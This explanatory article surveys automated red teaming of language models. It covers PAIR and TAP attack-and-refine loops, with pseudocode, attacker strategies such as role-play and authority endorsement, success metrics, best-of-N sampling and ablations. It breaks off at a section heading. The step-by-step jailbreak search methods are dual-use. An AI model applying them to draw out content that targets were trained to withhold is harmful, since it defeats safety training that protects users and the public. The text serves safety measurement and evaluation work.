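# Iterative refinement in automated red teaming: attacker models, tree search and feedback-driven rewriting

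## What an attack-and-refine loop is and how its success is counted

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. For large language models, this mostly means writing prompts that draw out content the developer wants the model to withhold. The main obstacle is safety training, which fine-tunes the model using human preferences and examples of harmful requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes how this training usually produces a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Developers may also layer filters on the model's inputs and outputs, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse.

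*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes jailbreaking as a search problem. Given a target model (the model under test), a harmful goal G, and a judge that takes a reply and the goal and returns true or false, the task is to find any prompt P, of any length, for which judge(target(P), G) is true. Attack-and-refine loops usually search with black-box access, which means they send prompts and read replies but never see the model's weights or internal calculations.

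People first did this work by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a public collection of 38,961 attacks. Human attackers are inventive and tend to try what real users would try, but their time is expensive. The survey *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) adds that crowdsourced attacks can start to follow templates, so collecting more of them adds little variety. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) treats automation as a complement to human creativity because it offers scale.

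Developers want that scale for measurement and for training data. A claim that a model resists attack means little if nobody has attacked it hard. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* that training a robust defence takes many varied attacks, which red teaming can supply. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes automated red teaming as a way to find and patch exploits in a browser agent before outsiders use them. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, and the search for a working attack can take the same form as for a jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI gave details of an internal system called GPT-Red. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it sends a prompt to a target model, reads the response, makes an adjustment and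 tries again.

### One round of the loop

In an attack-and-refine loop, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply counts as a success or scores how close it came. The judge may be another language model or a smaller classifier. The attacker model then receives the result and writes the next prompt.

The loop starts with a request that the target declines when someone asks it directly. The attacker model receives the request with standing instructions to reword it so that the target answers, while keeping the substance the same. It outputs a candidate prompt, perhaps one that sets the request inside a story, and a short program passes the prompt to the target. The judge compares the target's reply with the original request and scores it. If the target refuses and objects to one element of the story, the score is low, perhaps 1 out of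 10. The program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's record and asks for another attempt. Using this record, the attacker model can drop the element that drew the objection or abandon the story. The program stops when the judge reports a success or the budget runs out.

One pass through these steps is a round. In the simplest design, a round uses one attacker call (an output from the attacker model), one target call (a reply from the target) and one call to the judge. Some of the attacker model's prompts would still work if the program never returned the reply and the score to it. This feedback distinguishes refinement from plain repetition, so an evaluation needs to measure how much the feedback helps.

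A round is easy to confuse with a turn, which is one message and its reply within a single conversation with the target, and the literature uses "multi-turn" for both. The survey by Purpura and colleagues classes a group of iterative methods as multi-turn attacks, though it notes that they only keep track of earlier attempts on the same starting prompt. One of these methods is PAIR, the loop that Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. PAIR's attacker model receives the full history of its attempts, but the target answers each candidate with no context, so three rounds of PAIR are three separate one-turn conversations with the target. Crescendo, which the survey puts under the same heading, instead opens with harmless questions and escalates within one conversation, so the target's earlier replies become part of what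 it responds to. A designer can also combine rounds and turns by holding a whole conversation in every round.

### From generated questions to rewritten prompts

Before loops of this kind existed, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write tests for another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and Gopher itself wrote half a million questions from a one-line instruction. A classifier marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, a total of 18,444 failures. In this basic version, each question was written independently, and the large number of questions made up for the low failure rate. The group also tried using successful questions as examples for new ones, and training the question-writer on its successes. They were looking for natural questions that led to bad replies,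 whereas most later work uses jailbreak loops, which start from a fixed request and have to get that request answered.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated jailbreaking with a gradient-based search. The search looks for a string of tokens (word fragments) that, when added to the end of a request, makes the model likely to begin its answer with agreement. To compare it with PAIR, Chao and colleagues ran it for 500 steps of 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR was limited to 90. The search also needs the model's weights, so an attacker facing a closed model has to find a string on an open model and hope it works on the closed one too. The strings usually read as gibberish, which makes them easy to filter.

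When the strings Zou and colleagues had found failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one author reworded the readable part of each prompt, taking at most thirty seconds per request, and got nearly all of them through. PAIR and its successors use a language model to do the rewording. The prompts stay legible, the search needs no gradients, and the number of target calls falls by orders of magnitude.

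### Attack success rate and the test sets

Almost every paper in this field reports an attack success rate (ASR), but not all define it the same way. In HarmBench, ASR is the percentage of test cases that succeed, with one reply to each. Work on refinement usually reports the percentage of requests that succeed, where a request counts as a success if at least one attempt on it succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the term misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks when the number is a fraction of requests. The difference can be large, since an attack that works on one try in ten can succeed on nearly every request if given enough tries.

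The per-request figure therefore means little without the number of tries behind it. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, write the budget into the definition. Give each of n requests at most B target calls, and let s_i(B) be 1 if any of those replies to request i passes the judge and 0 if none does. Then

ASR@B = (s_1(B) + s_2(B) + … + s_n(B)) / n.

Every reply counts as a call, including each reply in a batch returned by one query. He and colleagues chose target calls as the unit because every black-box attack has to make them and anyone can count them, even for a closed model whose compute use is secret. Providers also limit them through rate limits and account suspensions. ASR@B never falls as B grows, but it rises faster for some attacks than for others, so an attack that beats another at 5 calls may do worse than it at 100.

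Even when an ASR is reported with its budget, it doesn't show whether a successful prompt would work again. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a prompt may succeed once by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) makes the number of repeat tests part of the metric and warns that ASR can drop sharply as that number goes from 1 to 10, because the stricter test removes such prompts.

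The requests mostly come from three public test sets. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their token search, has 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly and 500 harmful behaviours phrased as instructions. Jailbreak studies use the instructions. Many of the instructions are near-duplicates, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using a subset of 50 without the repeats. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image. Its 200 "standard" behaviours are self-contained requests modelled on older sets, and He and colleagues test on these 200. HarmBench also sets aside 100 behaviours for tuning and forbids tuning on the other 410.

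JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories. Its makers wrote 55 of them, took 18 from AdvBench, and took 27 from either HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. Each behaviour has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which exposes defences that refuse everything near a sensitive subject. Because the benchmarks share behaviours, good results on two of them are not fully independent. The benchmarks are also small. On the 50-request subset of AdvBench, one lucky reply changes the ASR by two percentage points.

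### What repetition achieves without feedback

Suppose that a single round succeeds on a request with probability p, and that the attacker starts afresh every time and learns nothing. All of T tries fail with probability (1 − p)^T, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.1, the chance that all T = 20 tries fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the independent-retry baseline is 88%. A refinement loop that succeeds 10% of the time in its first round and reaches 88% after twenty is therefore no evidence that feedback helps. If the first round had succeeded only 2% of the time, fresh retries would reach 33%, and a loop that reached 88% would be doing much better than retries alone. The formula assumes independent tries and one fixed p, but real requests differ in difficulty.

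Even a very small chance of success adds up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% over 90 tries, the maximum PAIR allows. They also sent each of their 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, 100 times with the wording unchanged. The model had given no successful reply to any of the requests when asked once. Over 100 tries, 50% of the requests succeeded at least once according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, and about 42% did according to an informal check by hand. A cruder judge, which looked only for the absence of refusal phrases, gave a figure of 100%, partly because it counted incoherent text as success.

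Chouldechova and colleagues got a higher success rate with fewer tries. They sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unaltered requests from the same Llama model, at a very high temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), and at least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 88% for the best of its 17 jailbreak methods, using a slightly different judge. This comparison overstates how well resending works, because the original study had found that the model answered 31% of the requests on the first ask, and Chouldechova and colleagues show that some of the requests, such as questions about dating apps, break no reasonable policy. The result from Nguyen and colleagues, which is still large, better indicates how well resending works against a real refusal.

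Best-of-N sampling is a stronger version of the same idea. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, apply random changes to a request, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals, send the result, and repeat with new random changes until something works or N tries are used up. The replies don't influence later prompts. With N at 10,000, the method reached an ASR of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of the time. A single plain request had succeeded on Claude 0.6% of the time. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 tries with random changes gave an ASR of 24%, three and a half times what resending the plain request achieved. Successful prompts worked only about 20% of the time when sent again.

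They also found that the growth of ASR with N roughly follows a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where a and b are constants fitted for each model. From the first 1,000 text tries, they could forecast the ASR at 10,000 tries with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the growth follows a clean power law, which makes longer-range forecasts doubtful.

There is a simpler way to get a retry curve when N is no larger than the number of tries already made. If k out of M stored tries on a request succeeded, the probability that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is 1 − C(M − k, N)/C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) averages this over all requests to get the ASR at each N. It also requires the tries behind any best-of-N figure to differ through randomness in either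 the prompt or the target and its defences. At temperature zero, a model gives much the same reply each time it receives a fixed prompt. When Hughes and colleagues sent plain requests repeatedly at that setting, 500 tries did hardly better than one.

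## Rewriting in a single chain: the PAIR algorithm

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR, is the simplest well-known attack-and-refine loop, and later studies often use it as a baseline. Chao and colleagues took the idea from social engineering, in which an attacker talks a person into giving something away. In PAIR, one language model is the attacker and another is the target.

### What the attacker model receives and writes

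The attacker model works from a system prompt, a set of instructions that stays in place for the whole run. It states the objective, explains that the target will receive only the candidate prompt, and specifies how a successful reply should begin. It also assigns the attacker model one of three strategies: role-playing, logical appeal, or endorsement by an authority. Chao and colleagues wrote a separate system prompt for each strategy, with examples of possible replies, ways to respond to them, and adversarial prompts with explanations of why they should work.

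In every round, the attacker model first writes a self-assessment, a few sentences that interpret the target's last reply and propose a change, and then writes the new prompt. Because a language model generates text from left to right, writing the assessment first means it can shape the prompt. This is a use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

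The program has to separate the prompt from the assessment, so it requires both in JSON. With an open attacker model, the program writes the first characters of the output and lets the model continue, which keeps the format intact, but closed models didn't allow this. GPT-3.5 also tended to invent an assessment in the first round, when it had no reply to assess.

If the attacker model's history of attempts grows too long for its context window, the program keeps only the most recent rounds. The target sees none of this history, so its earlier refusals can't make it more likely to refuse again. Any prompt that works is also self-contained, so a tester can save it and send it again. However, PAIR can't build up to a request over several messages. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, object that this leaves the attacker only "lexical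 tweaks" inside one prompt. They are right that everything has to fit in one message, but PAIR can change more than the wording, since it can replace the whole story between rounds.

The judge in the main experiments is Llama Guard, an open safety classifier that Chao and colleagues picked mainly because it raised few false alarms. It returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. In pseudocode, with several runs side by side, PAIR looks like this:

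```
PAIR(objective O, attacker A, target T, judge J, streams N, depth K)

for each of N streams, in parallel:
    instructions ← system prompt with O and one strategy
    history ← empty
    for round = 1 to K:
        assessment, P ← A(instructions, history)
        R ← T(P)               # T receives P and nothing else
        S ← J(P, R)            # 1 = jailbreak, 0 = no jailbreak
        if S = 1: return P     # success ends the search
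        add (assessment, P, R, S) to history
return failure
```

Scores from a yes-or-no judge give the attacker model very little information. A 1 ends the search, so every score in the history is a 0. The attacker's instructions describe a scale from 1 to 10, which could separate a near miss from a flat refusal, but Llama Guard doesn't score replies on that scale. The attacker model can only infer how close it came from the wording of the reply.

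### Thirty streams of three rounds

A stream is one independent run of the loop. N streams of at most K rounds each use at most N × K target calls, so a tester with a fixed number of calls has to trade breadth (N) against depth (K). A few long streams suit a request that needs gradual adjustment, while many short streams try more starting points.

Chao and colleagues chose 30 streams of 3 rounds each, for at most 90 target calls. They had tried up to 12 rounds and found that successes were most likely in the first or second. The attacker model samples at temperature 1, so streams with the same instructions still produce different prompts. The target runs at temperature 0, so the variety comes almost entirely from the attacker.

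These settings make PAIR mostly a broad, shallow search. If all 90 calls go ahead, the attacker model writes 30 of the prompts before seeing any reply, 30 after one failed attempt, and 30 after two. The streams also share no information, so the attacker can't use a refusal in one stream to improve its prompts in the other 29.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran PAIR with 8 streams of up to 12 rounds against a much stronger target, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and successes also clustered in the first two rounds. This supports short streams, but it is weak evidence about whether feedback helps. If every round had the same 30% chance of success and nothing carried over between rounds, 30% of streams would succeed in the first round, 21% in the second and 15% in the third, because successful streams stop. Real requests also differ in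 difficulty, and the easy ones drop out first, which makes the fall steeper.

### The original results

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. The results, from the July 2024 version of their paper, are now mainly of historical interest:

| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average target calls per success |
|---|---|---|
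| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – |

The last column leaves out the requests on which PAIR failed, so a low number doesn't mean that the target is easy to jailbreak. The 13.7 calls for Claude Instant are an average over three successes, while the other 97 requests used up their budgets. Some successes also seem to have needed little refinement. If all streams advance together, the first 30 target calls belong to the first round, so an average of 10 calls on Vicuna, an open chat model with little safety training, would mean that PAIR found many of the jailbreaks before the attacker model had received any feedback.

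PAIR's main achievement at the time was its speed and low cost. A successful attack on Vicuna took about half a minute and cost less than three cents. The gradient-based token search of Zou and colleagues took nearly two hours on a specialised processor and succeeded on 56% of the requests to the same model.

PAIR's readable prompts also transferred better to some other models. Of the PAIR prompts that worked on Vicuna, 27% also worked on GPT-4, compared with 4% for the token search. Filters that reject improbable text also had less effect on PAIR's prompts. On Vicuna, one such filter cut the token search's success rate from 56% to 3%, but PAIR's only from 88% to 81%. The filter had a much larger effect on PAIR on GPT-3.5, where the success rate fell from 51% to 17%. The defence tests reused prompts from attacks on undefended models. PAIR could have adapted its prompts if it had received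 the defended model's replies, so the tests don't measure how well the defences would hold against PAIR itself.

PAIR's success rate depends heavily on the setup. With Vicuna as the attacker, it succeeded on 62% of 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4 and 10% against Llama 2. In a later test by He and colleagues, PAIR used a 7-billion-parameter attacker and 100 target calls, and averaged 60.8% across five newer targets.

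### Which parts of PAIR produce the gain

To find out which components mattered, Chao and colleagues removed two parts of the attacker's instructions and reran the attack on Vicuna. The attack succeeded on 93% of requests with the full instructions, 87% without the self-assessment, and 76% without the worked examples.

The drop from 93% to 87% is too small to conclude much from. The full version scored 88% in the main experiment with the same attacker and target, so two runs of apparently the same setup differed by 5 points, almost as much as the self-assessment seemed to add. The 17-point drop without the examples is harder to attribute to chance. Chao and colleagues also noticed that the prompts became more direct and less inventive.

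The largest effect in this comparison comes from the examples, which supply the attacker model with human knowledge about persuasion before the first round. Neither test removed the feedback. An attacker model without the self-assessment still receives its earlier prompts and the target's replies, so the 87% doesn't measure how PAIR performs without refinement.

The choice of strategy also matters. On Vicuna, role-playing found 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks, and authority endorsement was typically the weakest of the three strategies. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports a different ranking, using the same three system prompts with a single stream, a Llama 3.1 8B attacker and 100 HarmBench requests. Authority endorsement came first on both targets, with a success rate of 69% after three rounds on Mistral 7B and 75% on Qwen3 0.6B,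 a very small model. Role-playing was the weakest, at 53% and 61%, so a tester who kept only role-playing because it did best in the tests by Chao and colleagues would have picked the wrong strategy for these models.

Maple and colleagues report every round separately, so their results also allow a rough comparison between refinement and variety at three target calls per request. On Mistral, the average strategy succeeded on 20% of requests in the first round, 40% by the second and 59% by the third. Using the three calls to send one first-round prompt from each of the three strategies succeeded on 48%. Three fresh first rounds with the same strategy would succeed on at most about 49%, according to the independent-retry formula, which gives a ceiling here because it ignores differences in difficulty between requests. Refinement therefore seems to have added about ten percentage points.

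The advantage disappeared on Qwen. Three rounds of refinement reached 67% on average, one prompt from each strategy reached 66%, and the ceiling for fresh retries was also about 67%. With only 100 requests and two small targets, these results don't settle how much feedback helps in general. They do suggest that refinement and variety work well together. With all three strategies and all three rounds, at least one prompt succeeded on 88% of requests for Mistral and 93% for Qwen, though this took up to nine target calls per request instead of three.

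### How much depends on the attacker model

Chao and colleagues also compared different attackers while keeping Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88% of requests, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Each success took an average of 10 target calls with Mixtral, 20 with Vicuna and almost 29 with GPT-3.5. They were surprised that GPT-3.5 did worst, since by their figures it was by far the largest of the three. They suggested that its safety training got in the way of writing attacks, and that its output was harder to keep in the required format. The comparison therefore doesn't separate a model's raw ability from how readily it writes attacks.

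Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, separated the two by fine-tuning 22 open models until they stopped refusing to write attacks. They then tested more than 600 attacker–target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests. They used PAIR, run as five streams of five rounds, and three other attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. Each attack had about 25 tries per request. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from physics to law.

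Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation was above 0.84 when they took the best attack for each attacker-target pair, but 0.67 for PAIR alone. The earlier comparison fits this trend once refusals are removed, since the modified Mixtral scored 0.40 on MMLU-Pro and the modified Vicuna 0.25. Part of the effect is basic competence, because a weak model may fail to produce a prompt in the right format, and the researchers counted those rounds as failures.

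More capable targets were harder to break, so what matters is the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues define it with the log-odds function, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. If a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t is the target's, then

gap = logit(a) − logit(t), and logit(ASR) = k × gap + b.

They fitted k and b separately for each target. The median line has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which gives an S-shaped curve. For an attacker that scores 0.62, the highest in the study, the curve predicts an ASR of about 68% on a target that scores 0.40, 31% on one that scores 0.62, and 9% on one that scores 0.80. The same attacker can therefore lose most of its success when testers point it at a newer, higher-scoring model.

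Changing the judge inside PAIR mattered much less. With the attacker fixed, a better judge picked out better prompts, but the share of requests with at least one success in 25 tries barely changed. Testers who can make that many tries will likely gain more from spending money on a stronger attacker than on a stronger judge.

Four early Llama models, including Llama 2 7B, are important exceptions to the curve because they resisted attack much better than their test scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to unusually heavy safety training, which would also help explain why PAIR's success rate was only 4% against Llama 2 but about 50% against the more capable GPT-4. MMLU-Pro is also only a proxy for attacking skill. Attack success correlated more closely with scores on the test's social-science sections than on its science and engineering sections, which may mean that persuasion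 draws on some of the same abilities. But multiple-choice questions about psychology don't measure persuasion directly, and a correlation across models can't show that those abilities cause attacks to succeed.

Some capable models make poor attackers for reasons that a general test would miss. Hagendorff and colleagues gave four reasoning models the same instructions and had them attack nine targets in conversations of up to ten turns. Counting all targets together, DeepSeek-R1 drew out the most harmful grade of answer on 90% of 70 requests, and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often announced its tactics to the target, and sometimes forgot its role and began to argue against the harmful request. These conversations differ from PAIR, but a PAIR attacker also has to keep its plans out of the prompt and stay on task. Special training can also make a model a better attacker than its general capability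 would predict. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, used reinforcement learning to train a small attacker to manipulate a larger model with access to tools, and raised its success rate on difficult tasks from 1.7% to 67%.

Untrained attackers now lag far behind the best targets. Franco ran PAIR with a 32-billion-parameter open model, its refusals removed, as the attacker. The attacks succeeded on 7.7% of 4,346 requests to Opus 4.8 and 4.7% of 3,766 requests to Fable 5, where a software fault cut the run short. A success counted only if at least four of five judge models confirmed it, a much stricter test than a single classifier. The low rates fit the capability curve, but better safety training could also produce them, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Franco later tested Fable 5.1 with other attacks and a newer attacker model. A stronger attacker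 could raise the success rate even if the target were no weaker, so Franco treats the comparison with Fable 5 as one between attacker–target pairs.

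## Branching and pruning: the TAP algorithm and later search methods

PAIR gives a stream that is making no progress as many rounds as one that has nearly worked. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) proposed a search that shifts the budget towards the more promising prompts. The method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), writes several new versions of each prompt, discards those that no longer make the original request, and continues only from the best of those that remain.

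### One round of TAP

TAP adds an evaluator, also a language model, to the attacker model and the target. As the judge, the evaluator scores each of the target's replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success. It also checks whether each candidate prompt still asks for the same information as the original request. If the request is about cutting down a stop sign, for example, a prompt about how a criminal might do it is on topic, but a prompt about repairing a fallen sign is not.

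Three numbers control the search: the branching factor b (how many new prompts the attacker model writes from each surviving prompt), the width w (how many prompts survive a round) and the depth d (the maximum number of rounds).

```
TAP(request Q, attacker A, target T, evaluator E, branching b, width w, depth d)

leaves ← one leaf with an empty history
for round = 1 to d:
    candidates ← b new prompts from A for each leaf, using that leaf's history
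    remove every candidate that E finds off topic
    for each remaining candidate P:
        R ← T(P)
        S ← E's score for R, from 1 to 10
        if S = 10: return P
        add (P, R, S) to the candidate's history
    leaves ← the w candidates with the highest scores
return failure
```

The off-topic check runs before prompts reach the target, so it saves target calls. The score cut runs after the target replies and stops the tree from growing exponentially. Each leaf carries only the history of its own path, so the attacker model can't use results from other branches.

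*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes TAP as a beam search, a standard technique that extends several candidates at once and keeps a fixed number of the best after each step. This only works if the scores separate near misses from flat refusals. With a yes-or-no judge like PAIR's, all the failures would tie, and TAP would choose arbitrarily which of them to keep.

If the branching factor b is 1 and the program skips both kinds of pruning, the tree becomes a single chain, which is one stream of PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues present PAIR as this special case of TAP. garak, a tool that scans language models for weaknesses, runs both attacks from the same TAP code. Its documentation describes its version of PAIR as equivalent to the original, but lists a branching factor of 4 and active pruning among the defaults, so a tester who wants the original algorithm should check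 the settings. Only one of garak's TAP tests is on by default. It sends a stored list of old TAP prompts, so it needs no attacker model or evaluator, but it involves no refinement.

### How large the tree can get

Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, which garak also uses as its defaults. The first round produces 4 prompts, and all of them survive because the limit is 10. The second round produces 4 × 4 = 16, of which 10 survive. Each of the other eight rounds produces 10 × 4 = 40. Before any off-topic pruning, the maximum number of target calls is therefore

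4 + 16 + 8 × 40 = 340.

Each of these prompts also needs an attacker call, an off-topic check and a score, so a full tree takes up to 1,360 model calls.

The reported averages are far lower, at 28.8 target calls per request on GPT-4, 22.5 on GPT-4-Turbo and 16.2 on GPT-4o, mainly because TAP stops at its first success. A run that succeeds in the second round uses at most 20 target calls, and one that succeeds in the third uses at most 60. Most successes on these models must therefore have come within the first three rounds, with few from later rounds.

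Early success can't fully explain the low number of target calls, though. When Mehrotra and colleagues put a safety filter in front of Llama 2, TAP never succeeded, but it averaged only 60.3 target calls. Off-topic pruning probably kept these trees much narrower than the maximum, and the search stops when no on-topic prompts remain.

### TAP against PAIR

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both attacks on 50 AdvBench requests, with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge:

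| Target | TAP success | TAP target calls | PAIR success | PAIR target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 98% | 11.8 | 94% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

On the three GPT-4 models, TAP succeeded more often than PAIR with fewer calls. The result on Claude 3 Opus is harder to interpret because TAP made twice as many calls as PAIR. PAIR never succeeded on Llama 2, and its average number of calls there suggests that it was limited to 60. If so, it could not have made as many calls as TAP did on Claude. The other baseline was the gradient-based token search of Zou and colleagues, so these results don't show how TAP compares with best-of-N sampling.

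TAP also did well against targets protected by Llama Guard, which in this test replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. TAP succeeded on 80% of requests to GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 22% for PAIR, though PAIR made fewer than half as many calls. The attacker model could adapt to the protected system in this test, unlike in the earlier defence tests of PAIR.

Later comparisons found a smaller advantage. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) tested TAP and PAIR on 12 mostly newer targets with 200 HarmBench requests, and each attack used about 40 queries on average. TAP beat PAIR on ten of the targets, but its average success rate was only 22%, compared with 18% for PAIR. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 20% of requests, down from 94% in the original paper. These two figures aren't directly comparable,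 because the requests and the judging differed and Guo and colleagues counted only replies with the highest harmfulness grade.

TAP doesn't always beat PAIR. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both methods on six older open models. TAP leads on the four Vicuna and Qwen models, by as much as 12 percentage points, but trails on both Llama 2 models, with 5.5% against PAIR's 7.5% on the smaller one and 10.5% against 15% on the larger.

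### What branching and pruning each add

To separate the two ideas, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time and attacked GPT-4-Turbo with the same 50 requests. The margins below are approximate 95% sampling errors, calculated from the number of requests:

| Version | Success | Margin (points) | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | ±10 | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | ±12 | 55.4 |
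| No branching | 48% | ±14 | 33.1 |

Removing the off-topic filter can lower the success rate, even though the target then receives more prompts, because the score cut still keeps only ten prompts per round. If the attacker model produces more than ten off-topic prompts in a round, they can take all ten places, and the next round then starts only from prompts that no longer make the original request. An off-topic prompt could easily be kept, because the target has less reason to refuse it and the judge may score a helpful but irrelevant reply above a refusal.

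This explanation is plausible, but the 12-point drop is only six requests. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 16 points, so this experiment alone can't establish that off-topic pruning raises the success rate. Guo and colleagues provide some support from a different setting, in which they used a tree of conversations to train an attacker model and then tested the model without a tree. When they left out the off-topic filter during training, the model's average success rate on three targets fell from 76% to 69%.

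The saving in target calls looks more convincing, since the average more than doubled without the filter. But that average seems too low. Without off-topic pruning, a failed search should use all 340 calls, so 14 failures out of 50 would push the average above 95 even if the successful searches used no calls. Either many failed runs ended early for some other reason, or the average doesn't count them in full.

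The no-branching version is the more informative comparison. A single chain sends far fewer prompts than a tree, so Mehrotra and colleagues restarted it 40 times on each request and counted a success if any restart succeeded. Both versions used the same attacker model, off-topic filter and judge, but only the full version could concentrate on its best prompts. The comparison therefore comes close to testing selection against fresh restarts. The 36-point difference is about twice its margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

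The restarts may have been very short, however. If the average of 33.1 calls includes failed requests, all 50 requests together used about 1,655 calls. The 26 failed requests went through 1,040 restarts, which leaves an average of at most 1.6 target calls per restart. This may be because, in the pseudocode, a single off-topic prompt removes the only branch of a one-branch tree and ends the run. Full TAP would then have been compared mostly with fresh first attempts rather than with chains that had ten rounds to improve.

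The ablation also used only one target, one attacker model and one small set of requests. It had no version that branched but pruned at random, so it doesn't show whether TAP benefits from its scores or simply from trying several continuations of each prompt.

### Breadth without ranking

Jao and Lampinen (2026) ran this missing control in *Value Probes*, although they were auditing models for bad behaviour, not jailbreaking them. In an audit, an auditor model holds long conversations with the target to see whether it will, for example, encourage a user's delusions or resort to blackmail. A judge scores every reply from 0 to 1, and the highest score is the result of the audit. In Petri, the standard tool, the auditor decides when to continue a conversation and when to go back and try something else.

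Jao and Lampinen replaced this with a beam search that ran four conversations in parallel. On each turn, the auditor wrote two possible messages for each conversation, the target answered all eight, and the search kept four of the resulting conversations. Over 12 turns, the target wrote 96 replies. Jao and Lampinen compared the methods on 18 behaviours and three sizes of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and let Petri use as many tokens as the beam search.

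Even when the program chose the four surviving conversations at random, the beam search beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and 0.15 on the other two. Ranking the conversations with Jao and Lampinen's method added only 0.06 to 0.10. When Claude Opus 4.8 ranked them instead, the gain over random selection on the largest model was 0.04 ± 0.07, so it could have been zero. In these audits, well over half of the improvement came from the structure of the search, and the rest came from choosing which branches to keep.

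The ranking method itself addresses a weakness in TAP. TAP ranks a prompt by the reply it has just received, but a conversation can be promising before the target has said anything harmful. Jao and Lampinen therefore estimate what each conversation is likely to lead to. For a conversation s whose latest reply has the score r(s), they define the value as

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × V(next),

where V(next) is either the average or the maximum value of the continuations that the audit explored. A harmless reply gets credit if a bad one follows, and the factor of 0.9 reduces that credit for each turn of delay. A value probe then predicts V from the target's internal activations with a simple linear formula. This makes ranking almost free, whereas the Claude judge needed 288 extra calls per audit, but it requires access to the model's weights. Probes trained on audits of the smallest Gemma 3 also worked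 on the newer Gemma 4 31B, where they beat random selection by 0.11.

Guo and colleagues' training experiment also suggests that breadth can help without ranking. When their tree grew too large, they kept a random selection of the branches that passed the filters. Training with this tree raised the attacker's average success rate by 9.8 points compared with training on separate conversations. The conversations became more varied as the branching factor rose from 1 to 4, but less varied at 8, when the attacker model started to produce near-duplicates.

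These proportions may not apply directly to TAP. A moderately bad reply earns partial credit in an audit, but a jailbreak search has to reach a fixed threshold, so good ranking may matter more for jailbreaks.

### Sharing information between branches

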